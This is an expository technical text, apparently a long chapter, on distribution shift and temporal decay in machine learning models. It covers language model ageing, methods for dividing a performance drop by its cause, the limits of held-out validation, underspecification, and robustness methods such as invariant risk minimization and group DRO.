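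*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on language models trained only on Polish from before 1918, cites a 2021 finding by Lazaridou and colleagues that scale alone did not repair the decline in performance on later text. It also cites 2022 work on eight tasks, in which continued pretraining on newer text recovered only part of the loss.

Newer models may decline faster. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a paper about legal questions, describes a result from FreshBench, a benchmark of dated preprints, news articles and Wikipedia edits. The newer models were more capable overall but often lost accuracy more quickly on material from after their release. A newer model can still be the better choice if it starts far enough ahead to stay more accurate despite the faster decline.

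Thomas and colleagues also tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, released in 2026, and sorted the scores by the date of the test material. On questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020, both versions did better on later articles. When choosing which paper belongs at each citation in scientific texts from 2012 to 2025, both did worse on later texts. Neither trend is good evidence of ageing, because all the news articles predate the models by years and the later citation tasks may be harder. If scientists now cite more papers, for instance, each task has more candidates.

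The models in the GPT-5.6 tests also had no search tools, so the news questions measured what the weights had stored. A deployed model with the same weights may do much better on new events if it can look up recent articles.

### Dividing a drop by its cause

A drop in accuracy can come from changed inputs, from a changed P(y|x) or from both. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, worked out a way to divide it. Let R_old(x) be the model's average loss on an input x under the old P(y|x), and R_new(x) its average loss on the same input under the new one. Comparing the two makes sense only for inputs that occur in both periods, so the method uses a shared distribution of inputs with density proportional to

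p_old(x) p_new(x) / (p_old(x) + p_new(x)).

This is large only where both densities are large. Writing E_old, E_new and E_shared for averages over the three input distributions, the total increase in loss is

(E_shared[R_old] − E_old[R_old]) + E_shared[R_new − R_old] + (E_new[R_new] − E_shared[R_new]).

The middle term is the part due to a changed P(y|x), and the outer terms are the part due to changed inputs.

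Suppose a bank's model makes errors on 10% of returning customers and 30% of first-time customers. Later, these rates rise to 15% and 40%, and the share of applicants who are first-time customers rises from 20% to 80%. The shared distribution has equal numbers of both groups, and the calculation changes the customer mix and the error rates separately, one at a time.

| Returning / first-time customers | Error rates | Overall error |
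|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | Old | 14% |
| 50% / 50% | Old | 20% |
| 50% / 50% | New | 27.5% |
| 20% / 80% | New | 35% |

Of the 21-point rise in error, the changed mix of customers accounts for 13.5 points and the changed relation for 7.5. This split depends partly on the choice of shared distribution. The changed relation would account for 6 points if the old and new error rates were compared on the original mix, and 9 if they were compared on the later mix. Cai and colleagues tried other shared distributions and found that their conclusions changed little.

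With real data, the method trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and gives more weight to examples that the classifier can't place confidently. It needs some labelled data from the new period, though less than retraining would. If changed inputs cause most of the accuracy loss, reweighting the old data or collecting examples of the unfamiliar kind may be enough to repair the model. If most of the loss comes from a changed relation between inputs and labels, the model probably needs new labels or an additional input.

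*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to five tabular datasets, with gradient-boosted trees as the reference model. It examined 169 pairs of training and test conditions between which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. A change in P(y|x) was the main cause of the drop in 80% of the pairs according to the paper's introduction, and in 87.2% according to its results section. The revised version, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, still finds this kind of change the most common.

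The natural shifts that Liu and colleagues examined most closely show where the finding comes from:

| Prediction | Training data | Test data | Drop in points | Share due to changed relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California | Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Change of address | Mississippi | Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Length of taxi ride | New York City | Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska | Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
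| Severity of accident | California | Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 | New York, 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |

Only the last row compares two dates, and there the changed relation accounts for less than one point over seven years. Liu and colleagues note that changed inputs were prominent only in their comparisons over time. So their main result is strong evidence about moving a model to another place, but it doesn't establish that a changed P(y|x) is the usual reason tabular models lose accuracy over time. The last row doesn't rule that out either, because it covers only one dataset.

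The income example also shows how a missing variable can make the relation appear to change. People with the same education and occupation earned different incomes in California and Puerto Rico, and Liu and colleagues suspected that command of English was part of the reason. When they added it to the inputs, the drop in accuracy shrank from about 10 points to about 2, much as the one-input model improves when given its hidden x₂. Adding the same variable did not significantly improve a model moved from California to South Dakota, so which variable to add depends on what has changed.

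Other methods treat concept shift as the part of a decline in performance that other causes don't explain. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) does this for credit scores that have become worse at separating good borrowers from bad ones. It tests whether a changed mix of borrowers can explain the decline, then whether changed inputs can, and attributes the rest to the model itself. Any error in the earlier steps also ends up in the remainder and looks like concept shift.

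Engineers can also learn about the cause by trying repairs. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes a network that detects attacks on a physical testbed. After training on 2015 data, the network raised about three or four false alarms an hour on 2017 data, too many for practical use. Its developers recalibrated the old model with 2017 data and retrained a separate model. They concluded that the testbed's configuration had changed the relation itself and that retraining was the more reliable repair.

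### Correlations that changed

Stock and government bond returns are a well-known example of a changing correlation. For most of the two decades before 2022, they tended to move in opposite directions in the United States, so bonds cushioned losses on stocks. In 2022, as inflation surged and interest rates rose, stocks and bonds both fell sharply.

As a made-up example of such a reversal, suppose stock and bond returns both have mean zero and variance 1, and their correlation changes from −0.5 to 0.5. The best linear prediction of the bond return changes from −0.5 times the stock return to 0.5 times it. A frozen model that still uses −0.5 has an expected squared error of 1.75, compared with 0.75 for a model that uses 0.5 and 1 for a model that ignores stocks. The variance of a portfolio split equally between stocks and bonds rises from 0.25 to 0.75. As in the one-input example, recent pairs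 of returns would reveal the change even if neither series looked unusual by itself.

Vela and colleagues found similar reversals when predicting a hospital's waiting times. They refitted a ridge regression on a moving window of three months and tracked the weight on each input. A higher average age among the waiting patients sometimes lengthened the predicted wait, sometimes shortened it and sometimes had no effect. Some of these reversals may be noise, since three months of data can give unstable weights when the inputs are correlated.

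Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from internet searches, is the best-known failure of this kind. Yao and colleagues recall that its predictions were remarkably good in 2008 but double the true incidence in 2013. A likely explanation is that people search when they are worried, not only when they are ill. If news reports lead healthy people to look up flu symptoms, the same number of searches corresponds to fewer cases, so P(y|x) has changed.

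A network that receives only search counts can't tell whether people are searching because they have flu or because they're worried about it. But health agencies publish flu figures after a short delay, so information about the current relation between searches and flu cases was available. A model that also received recent official figures could have scaled down its estimates without any change to its weights.

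### Frozen models that held up

Some frozen models lose little or no accuracy. Two of the models that Vela and colleagues studied, one of patient traffic and one of the weather, had almost unchanged errors for several years. This was despite a downward drift and serious outliers in the patient data, and strong seasonal swings in the weather data. These results support the earlier point that changed inputs need not hurt a model that has learned the right relation.

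*Predicting Delayed Train Trajectories on the Dutch Railway Network* (2026) reports a similar result for ensembles of decision trees. Models that used only the layout of the rail network did not lose accuracy when tested on later periods. This makes sense because tracks and stations change slowly and probably affect delays in much the same way from month to month.

Adding weather data made these models perform worse on other months. Both the distribution of the weather inputs and their importance for the predictions changed over time, but the researchers did not establish that these changes caused the decline. The definition of a delay also caused problems because it used a fixed percentile threshold, whose practical meaning changed as conditions on the network changed.

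Vela and colleagues recommend leaving out the inputs whose importance fluctuates most. This can make a frozen model more stable, but it discards information that is useful while the old relation lasts. In the one-input example, ignoring x₁ makes predictions much worse before the correlation reverses and improves them afterward.

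## Why held-out validation misses later failures

An engineer deciding whether to leave out x₁ would normally compare models with and without it on held-out data. If all the data come from the regime with ρ = 0.8, the model that uses x₁ has an error of 0.36 and the model that ignores it has an error of 3.6, so the engineer keeps x₁. When the correlation later falls to −0.8, the error of the model that uses x₁ rises to 2.92, and the error of the model that ignores it falls to 0.4. The comparison was done correctly, but it could not reveal this reversal because the held-out data contained no examples of the new dependency.

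### What a random held-out set estimates

In the usual form of held-out validation, a program shuffles the past data and sets aside a random part, say a fifth. The average loss of a model f on this part estimates

π₁R₁(f) + π₂R₂(f) + …,

where Rₖ(f) is the expected loss in regime k and πₖ is that regime's share of the collected data. A regime that begins after data collection has a share of zero, so the loss in that regime has no effect on the estimate, however large it is.

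A bigger held-out set doesn't help. With 10,000 held-out examples from ρ = 0.8, a 95% confidence interval for the error runs from about 0.35 to 0.37. The later error of 2.92 is far outside it, because the interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling the old regime.

A time-based split, in which every evaluation example is later than the training examples, has the same problem if the change comes after the last evaluation example. But it can reveal a change that has already begun. Suppose ρ fell to −0.8 in the last fifth of the collected data and stays there after deployment. The engineer can hold out either a random fifth of the data or the latest fifth.

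| Held-out data | Weight learned from the rest | Held-out error | Error after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth | 1.48 | 0.77 | 2.00 |
| Latest fifth | 1.80 | 2.92 | 2.92 |

The time-based split correctly indicates that the model will fail on later data. The random split gives a misleading score but produces a better model, because a fifth of its training data come from the new regime. A split can therefore be good for estimating future error or for training a model without being good for both.

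### Leakage across time

Random splits can also give misleading scores through leakage, which occurs when training uses information that would not be available at the time of prediction. If a program shuffles dated records before splitting them, it may hold out Tuesday's record but train the model on Monday's and Wednesday's. The model can then estimate Tuesday's value from both days, whereas in real use it has only past records.

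Suppose the target is a level that moves each day by a random step with variance 1. A model trained on the levels from the days before and after a held-out day can average them, with an expected squared error of 0.5. For a day 30 days after the last training record, the model's best prediction is the last known level, with an expected squared error of 30. Any input that changes slowly, such as an account number that grows with each new customer, can identify the period, so the model can use neighbouring days even without a timestamp.

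*TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev et al., 2024) examined 100 datasets from existing tabular benchmarks and found leakage in 11, including popular datasets on electricity prices and bicycle rentals. The causes included errors in data preparation, near-duplicate records and unsuitable splits. Among the datasets without quality problems, 53 may contain changes over time, but only 15 have the timestamps needed for a time-based split.

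### Scores and rankings on later data

Rubachev and colleagues tested how much the choice of split matters on their own benchmark, whose tasks include predicting loan defaults, house prices and delivery times. They made three time-based splits of each dataset by sliding a window over the records, and three random splits with training, validation and test sets of the same sizes. They compared the plain MLP, MLP-PLR, XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) and TabR (a network that looks up similar training examples), and averaged the results over the three splits of each kind and 15 random initialisations.

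Scores were worse overall on the later test sets and generally varied more between runs. The models' ranking changed too. XGBoost's advantage over the MLPs shrank on six of the eight datasets, and how TabR compared with the other models depended on the split.

Rubachev and colleagues suggest that tree ensembles may exploit leakage in random splits. This is plausible, since a tree can split a slowly changing input into narrow ranges that correspond to short periods, but they did not test it separately. The relations the trees learned may also have held less well in later data. XGBoost still had the second-best average rank there, at 2.9 out of 18 methods, behind an ensemble of MLP-PLR networks at 2.4.

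The gap between random and time-based scores doesn't measure leakage alone, since the latest records may also be harder to predict for any model.

### Training lag and validation bias

Cai and Ye reached a seemingly opposite conclusion on the same benchmark. They kept the latest data as the test set and changed only how they divided the earlier data between training and validation. For neural networks, this division affects the final model because the validation data determine when to stop training. The benchmark's standard procedure trains on the older part and validates on the newer part. When Cai and Ye divided the data randomly instead, test performance improved by 2.17% on average over 11 methods. The gains ranged from 0.73% for MLP-PLR to 4.30% for the plain MLP.

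Cai and Ye traced the improvement to two causes. One is training lag, the gap between the training data and the period of use. A time-based validation set holds the most recent records, so the model never trains on them. To isolate this effect, they kept the validation and test sets fixed and moved the training data closer to the test period. Performance improved by 1.62% on average across three methods. ModernNCA gained the most, 2.19%, which makes sense because it predicts from similar training examples.

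The other cause is validation bias. If the validation data are much closer in time to the training data than the test data are, validation underestimates the shift, and the engineer may keep a model that performs well only in the near future. With the same training and test sets, using a validation set at a more realistic distance in time from the training data improved performance by 0.59%.

Cai and Ye propose a backward split, which trains on the most recent data and validates on older data, about as far before the training period as the test data are after it. In their experiments, validating on earlier rather than later data lowered performance by 0.91%, but training on recent records raised it by 1.62%. The backward split gave nearly the same average gain as random division but was much more stable.

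| Division of the earlier data | Gain over the standard time-based split | Change in the standard deviation of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.17% | +154% |
| Backward in time | 2.18% | +17% |

Backward validation assumes that data from before the training period differ from the training data about as much as data from after it do. This is reasonable for steady drift or regular cycles, but not for a single abrupt change. In the example where ρ fell in the last fifth of the data, a model trained only on that fifth would learn the weight 0.2 and have an error of 0.36 after deployment. Its error on the earlier data would be 2.92, so backward validation would reject the best available model.

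The two papers disagree less than it seems, because both test their final models on later data. Cai and Ye show that a random split can be better for model selection, but not that its validation score predicts later performance. Their result fits the table with the two held-out fifths, where the random split produced the better model but a worse estimate of later performance. An engineer could also choose the settings with a time-based split and then retrain on all the data. Retraining removes the lag but leaves no held-out data for deciding when to stop training. Importance-weighted validation gives more weight to held-out examples that resemble later inputs, but it cannot correct for a change in P(y|x).

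### Models that validation cannot tell apart

Validation may not find a set of weights that works both before and after a change, even when one exists. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different predictors that perform equally well on held-out data.

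The earlier case in which x₁ and x₂ were identical throughout training is a simple example. The weights (1, 1) and (2, 0) both fit any data from that period perfectly, but only (1, 1) stays correct when the correlation changes. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the loss. With identical inputs, it changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them never changes. The starting weights, which are usually random, therefore determine on their own which solution training reaches. A run that starts at (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), and one that starts at (1, −1) ends at (2, 0).

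D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with structural failures, in which the best predictor on the training data has to use an unreliable clue. They mention a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The ink improved predictions on the training data, perhaps because the doctors knew things that the photographs didn't show. Every network trained on those photographs would probably rely on the ink. With underspecification, networks trained in the same way fail differently, and some may not fail at all.

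An engineer can test whether a training procedure is underspecified by retraining a model several times, changing only an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, and comparing the results on stress tests. These tests may score groups of patients separately, use data from another instrument, or change one feature of an input to see how the output responds. The procedure is underspecified if the models perform similarly on held-out data but differently on the stress tests. D'Amour and colleagues found underspecification in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

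Stress tests add information that a random held-out set lacks, but someone has to think of the relevant change first. They also can't fix the one-input model, because no single weight is right in both regimes.

### When a better validation score carries over

Validation might still be useful if it overstates later accuracy by a predictable amount and ranks the models correctly. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that it often does both. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and compared each model's accuracy on held-out data with its accuracy on shifted data.

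They plotted the accuracies on the probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1 and about 98% becomes 2. For many shifts, the models lay close to a straight line. In one satellite image dataset, the training images came from 2002 to 2013 and the test images from 2016 to 2018, and the score after the shift was the accuracy in the worst-performing region. For these images, a straight line accounted for 98.4% of the variation among 162 models. More training data, longer training and different settings moved models along the line but rarely off it.

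Miller and colleagues offer a mathematical model of how such a line can arise. The inputs of two classes form Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. The shift multiplies μ by α and σ by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the weights of any classifier trained beforehand, so this movement hardly matters. For linear classifiers, the result is

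Φ⁻¹(later accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(earlier accuracy),

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit function and the deviation from the line shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. With α/γ = 0.7, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy falls to 91.9%, and one with 84.1% falls to 75.8%. Both lose accuracy, but the better classifier stays ahead.

The relation depends on the assumption that the shift has a random direction. Miller and colleagues note that it can fail if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction. It can also fail without an adversary when a correlation reverses, because the models have learned to use that correlation.

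The one-input example shows the difference between a mild change and a reversal. Here are the errors of three models, all trained at ρ = 0.8 but with different limits on the size of the weight:

| Weight on x₁ | Held-out error, ρ = 0.8 | Later error, ρ = 0.7 | Later error, ρ = −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.4 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 1.80 |
| 1.8 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 2.92 |

After the small change, validation has still picked the best of the three. After the reversal, it has picked the worst.

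Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. On a dataset of breast cancer tissue, models with 95% accuracy on held-out images had from about 50% to 95% accuracy on images from a new hospital. The variation remained after they averaged each model over ten training runs, so random seeds alone don't explain it. When they added random noise to small photographs, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation if the noise was independent from pixel to pixel, but 93% if the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs.

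### Benchmarks that miss harmful reversals

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that a straight-line relationship between held-out and later accuracy is often a sign of an unsuitable test. They study spurious correlations, which help on the training data but don't hold reliably elsewhere. If a shift leaves these correlations mostly intact, models that rely on them keep their advantage, and better held-out accuracy goes with better later accuracy. A benchmark with such a shift can't show whether a model would stay accurate if the correlations disappeared.

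Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift does reveal this reliance, and prove that the strong positive relation between the two accuracies then disappears. A related paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes one such condition, that the non-causal correlation must reverse after the shift or become much weaker relative to the noise. Most of the leading benchmark datasets they examined still show a straight-line relation between the two accuracies.

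Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a collection of chest X-rays in which many of the images of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube does well on held-out images from the same collection but may miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. A new test set from another hospital would not expose the problem if most of its patients with collapsed lungs also had tubes.

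Validation on held-out data can favor the method that does worse once a misleading clue is reversed. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compared ERM with invariant risk minimization, a training method that looks for relations that hold in every training condition, on nine combinations of text dataset and misleading clue. On held-out data, ERM was better in all nine, by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points. After the researchers reversed the clue, ERM was worse in all nine, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. The reversals were artificial, so these numbers don't show how large the losses would be in normal use.

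Noisy labels can also turn the relation between held-out accuracy and accuracy after a shift negative. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), researchers trained models on images of digits whose colour was a misleading clue to the label, then tested them on correctly labelled images where that link was weaker. Models with higher held-out accuracy did better after the shift when few training labels were wrong, but worse when many were. On satellite images with noisy labels, the relation stayed positive if training stopped before the models had fitted every wrong label. Larger datasets did not solve the problem and sometimes seemed to make it worse.

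Higher held-out accuracy can predict higher accuracy after a shift across a whole test set, yet predict lower accuracy on part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed a method to search for groups of test examples with this negative relation. Some of these groups contained more than half of the standard test set. According to MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, chest X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining or an enlarged central chest cavity. Because the method looks for such groups, the results show that they exist but not how often a random subgroup would behave this way.

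Given Miller and colleagues' findings, validation on old satellite images is still a sensible way to choose a model for later ones, if the later images differ from the old ones in the same way as in their test. But the straight line they found doesn't establish that the same model would withstand a reversed dependency. Neither that line nor benchmarks chosen to contain harmful reversals can show how common such reversals are in practice.

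### Scoring each prediction before learning from it

A fixed split gives one score for one model at one cutoff. If labels keep arriving, an engineer can instead use each new example first as a test and then as training data. This is called prequential, or predict-then-learn, evaluation. The model predicts yᵢ from xᵢ using weights wᵢ₋₁, which depend only on earlier examples. Once the label arrives, the engineer records the loss and updates the weights. After t examples, the average loss is

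(1/t) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ, wᵢ₋₁)).

Barboza and colleagues scored their decision tree this way. Each example is used exactly once as test data that comes after the training data, so future labels can't leak into the prediction as long as the inputs contain no information from the future.

The plain average reacts slowly to a change. If the one-input model makes 1,000 predictions at ρ = 0.8 and then 100 at ρ = −0.8, with no updates to its weights, its average loss is about 0.59, even though its current expected loss is 2.92. A forgetting factor, which multiplies the weight of each past example at every step, would raise the average to about 1.98 if set to 0.99. A smaller factor would make the average react faster but also make it noisier, because it would rest on fewer examples.

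If a model is updated during evaluation, its score includes the effect of those updates, so it can be far too favourable for a network that will run with frozen weights. Testing a frozen network requires leaving out the learning step. If a bank learns only after a year whether a borrower has repaid, the evaluation should also wait a year before using that label. A simple baseline is useful too, because repeating the last label can score well on data that change slowly.

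### Measuring how long a model stays useful

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, separate the effect of an outdated model from that of harder data much as Thomas and colleagues did for language models, by comparing an old model with one trained on data from the later period. If A(t, τ) is the accuracy at time τ of a model trained at time t, the share of achievable accuracy that the old model retains is

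g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ),

with values above 1 counted as 1. Iovine and colleagues build two measures on this comparison. The Temporal Adaptation Score (TAS) compares the old model's average accuracy over the following periods with the average accuracy of newly trained models. The Stability Horizon is the longest time after training at which g is still at or above a chosen threshold.

These measures were applied to two of the Wild-Time tasks. On the yearbook portraits, one system's accuracy fell from about 99% to 77% around 1970, but its TAS was still close to 90%, which implies that newly trained models averaged only about 86%. By these rough figures, harder data account for about 13 points of the drop and an outdated model for about 9.

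The table shows some results for satellite images. Fine-tuning here means updating the same network on each new year's data, and Synaptic Intelligence does this while limiting changes to weights that mattered for earlier data.

| Method | Same-period accuracy | Later accuracy | TAS | Stability Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 31.9% | 25.7% | 74.6% | 4.5 years |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 30.8% | 26.8% | 80.1% | 4.8 years |
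| Fine-tuning | 32.5% | 27.1% | 75.9% | 5.1 years |

Synaptic Intelligence has the best TAS, but fine-tuning is slightly more accurate on later images. TAS measures each method against its own newly trained version, so a method can get a high score partly because the new version performs poorly. An engineer who cares about correct predictions should look at later accuracy first and use TAS to interpret it.

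The horizons depend heavily on the threshold. Iovine and colleagues set it at 0.6 for the satellite images, so a model would still count as stable if its accuracy were 20% when a new model could reach 32%. The definition also uses the last time g reaches the threshold, so it ignores any earlier dip below that level.

A third measure, the Drift Horizon, adds up a model's yearly deviations from its starting accuracy, after subtracting a small tolerance, and records when the total passes a threshold. It doesn't use newly trained models for comparison, so harder data can shorten it too. Most methods had values of around six years, which Iovine and colleagues interpret as a common limit to adaptation. This is doubtful because they followed each model for at most six years and recorded a 7 if the total never passed the threshold. For fine-tuning, eight of the ten values were 7.

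All three measures need labels from the later periods, so an engineer can calculate them only for past models. They can help set a retraining schedule if the dependencies keep changing at a similar pace. In the one-input example, the old model stays useful until ρ changes, and no amount of data from the old regime would let an engineer predict when that will happen.

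## Training on dependencies that hold across conditions

If nobody can predict when a dependency will change, an engineer can try to train a network that doesn't rely on it. The weights stay fixed after training, but the engineer wants the network to use only dependencies that held in every past condition and will probably continue to hold. Success depends on the information the training data contain about past changes.

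### Why ERM prefers a strong but temporary clue

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give an example with two inputs, where X₁ is a cause of the target Y and X₂ is an effect of it:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

Suppose σ² = 10. The best prediction of Y from X₁ alone is X₁, with an expected squared error of 10. The best prediction from both inputs is (1/11)X₁ + (10/11)X₂, with an error of 0.91. ERM therefore gives the effect, X₂, ten times as much weight as the cause, X₁.

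This is a good choice as long as X₂ keeps following Y. But if the instrument that measures X₂ breaks and reports one million, the prediction will be off by about 900,000, while the rule that uses only X₁ will work as before. The weights also depend on σ². At σ² = 20 they are 1/21 and 20/21, whereas the best weight for X₁ when it is used alone is always 1.

An engineer who keeps the data from σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 separate can see which rule holds in both, but pooling and shuffling the data hides this. Arjovsky and colleagues note that the makers of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would be alike. This made the test fairer by the usual standard but discarded information about what is stable across writers.

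### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST to test whether a network can learn to ignore a temporary clue. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped the label at random for 25% of images. They coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the final label at a rate that depended on the environment (the set of conditions from which the data come).

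| | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit matches the label | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour matches the label | 80% | 90% | 10% |

The label noise is essential because the digit would otherwise predict the label perfectly, and ERM could fit the labels without using colour. With the noise, colour is the better predictor in training, where it matches the label 85% of the time on average. When the digit and the colour point to different labels, the colour is right about 65% of the time, so the most accurate rule for the pooled training data uses only colour. That rule is 10% accurate in the test environment.

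The table compares ERM with invariant risk minimization (IRM), the training method that the paper proposes.

| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule using only the digit | 75% | 75% |

ERM's 87.4% is higher than the 85% that the best possible rule would average on new images from the training environments, so the network had probably memorized some of its training examples. IRM's accuracy was close to that of the network trained on images without colour, although nothing in IRM's training specified that colour was the unreliable clue.

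### How invariant risk minimization works

IRM treats a network as two parts, a representation Φ that extracts features from the input and a classifier w that turns them into a prediction. Writing Rᵉ for the expected loss in environment e, it looks for the Φ and w that

minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), provided that w is the best classifier on top of Φ in every training environment.

Colour fails this condition because a classifier that sees only colour should be 80% confident in the first training environment and 90% confident in the second, so no single colour-based classifier is best in both. A classifier that sees only the digit should be 75% confident in each.

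Solving this problem exactly is hard because every candidate Φ requires a separate search for the best classifier in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a simpler version, IRMv1, in which Φ produces the prediction itself and training minimizes

Σₑ { Rᵉ(Φ) + λ [dRᵉ(s·Φ)/ds at s = 1]² }.

Here s is a number that multiplies the network's output. If a slightly larger or smaller s would reduce the loss in some environment, the derivative there isn't zero and the penalty is positive. A network that relies on colour and predicts with 85% confidence is overconfident in one environment and underconfident in the other, so the penalty is positive in both. The engineer chooses the constant λ to set how much accuracy to give up for invariance.

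The method requires knowing which environment each example came from, but only during training. The environments must also differ in how closely the misleading clue matches the label. If colour had matched the label 85% of the time in both training environments, it would have looked just as invariant as the digit, and IRM would have kept it. For data collected over time, an engineer could treat past periods as environments, but IRM would also keep a clue whose relation to the label stayed the same in all of them, even if that relation reversed the next day.

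### Protecting the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) divides the training data into groups and chooses weights that minimize the expected loss in whichever group has the highest loss:

minimize over w: max over groups g of E_g[L(y, f(x, w))].

In the one-input example with 90% of the data from ρ = 0.8 and the rest from ρ = −0.8, ERM learned the weight 1.64, which has an error of 0.39 in the common regime and 2.43 in the rare one. With the two regimes as groups, group DRO gives the weight 1.0, which has an error of 1.0 in both. This lowers the error in the rare regime but raises the average error from 0.59 to 1.0.

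Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) adapted the method to deep networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Their algorithm assigns each group a share, raises the shares of groups with high losses, and scales each training step by the share of the example's group. The network needs group labels only during training.

In one task, the network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds in images the researchers made by pasting photographed birds onto new backgrounds. Waterbirds usually appear against water. Each combination of bird and background is a group, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. The other tasks are recognizing blond hair in celebrity portraits, where few blond people are men, and judging whether one sentence contradicts another, where words such as "never" are a misleading clue.

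At first, group DRO did little better than ERM on two of the three tasks. On the portraits, both methods were 41.1% accurate in the worst group. The networks could fit nearly every training example, so the training loss was close to zero in all groups, which left almost nothing for group DRO to balance. Group DRO worked well only after Sagawa and colleagues stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either by penalizing large weights much more strongly than usual or by ending training early. The table shows the results after tuning.

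| Task | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 63.7% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| Hair colour | 47.8% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 66.4% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

These gains are large compared with the loss of 1.4 to 3.5 points in average accuracy. But the researchers knew the misleading clue in advance and defined the groups around it. In Colored MNIST, the choice of groups would determine whether group DRO favoured the digit over colour. If the groups were the two training environments, following colour would give at least 80% accuracy in each, so group DRO would not favour the digit. If the groups were the four combinations of colour and label, following colour would give 0% in two of them, while following the digit would give 75% in all four.

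Group DRO also protects only against new mixtures of the groups it was trained on. With one-input training data from ρ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9, it would give a weight of 1.5. If ρ then fell to −0.8, the error would be 2.05, about five times the error of always predicting zero. Arjovsky and colleagues make a similar objection to methods that minimize the worst loss over environments. They argue that IRM can extrapolate further, because a relation that is truly invariant also holds outside the range of the training environments.

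### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, showed that this extrapolation requires strong conditions. In their model, the label affects two sets of hidden features. It shifts the stable features by the same amount in every environment, and the changing features by an amount that depends on the environment. The network's input is a function of all these features. When this function is linear, the best solution to IRM's original problem uses only the stable features if there are more training environments than changing features, and otherwise also relies on changing features.

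Suppose, for example, that two changing clues are equally noisy. One has strength 1 in the first environment and 3 in the second, while the other has strength 3 and then 1. Neither is stable alone, but their sum has strength 4 in both environments. IRM would use the sum because it passes the invariance test and improves the predictions. If the strengths later became −1 and −3, the sum would point to the wrong label. A third training environment with strengths of 2 and 1 would have shown that the sum can change too, since its strength there would be 3.

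Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, for nonlinear functions, even a nearly perfect score on IRM's penalized objective doesn't guarantee invariance. They draw a ball around the typical values of the changing features in each training environment and construct a network that ignores these features inside the balls but uses them outside. Almost no training examples lie outside the balls, so the network looks invariant. With 1,000 changing features of variance 1, and balls 22% wider than an example's typical distance from the centre, at most about one training example in 37 trillion would lie outside. Nearly all examples from a sufficiently different environment would lie outside, where the network behaves like one trained with ERM. If the changing features' relationship with the label has also reversed strongly enough, the network gets almost every answer wrong.

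This theorem shows that such a network exists, but it doesn't show that training would find it. It does remove the guarantee that was the main theoretical reason to prefer IRM to ERM. Arjovsky and colleagues had acknowledged that they could not prove a guarantee for nonlinear networks, though two environments were often enough in their experiments. Colored MNIST is an easy case by the linear standard because it has two training environments and only one changing clue, while ordinary photographs may contain hundreds.

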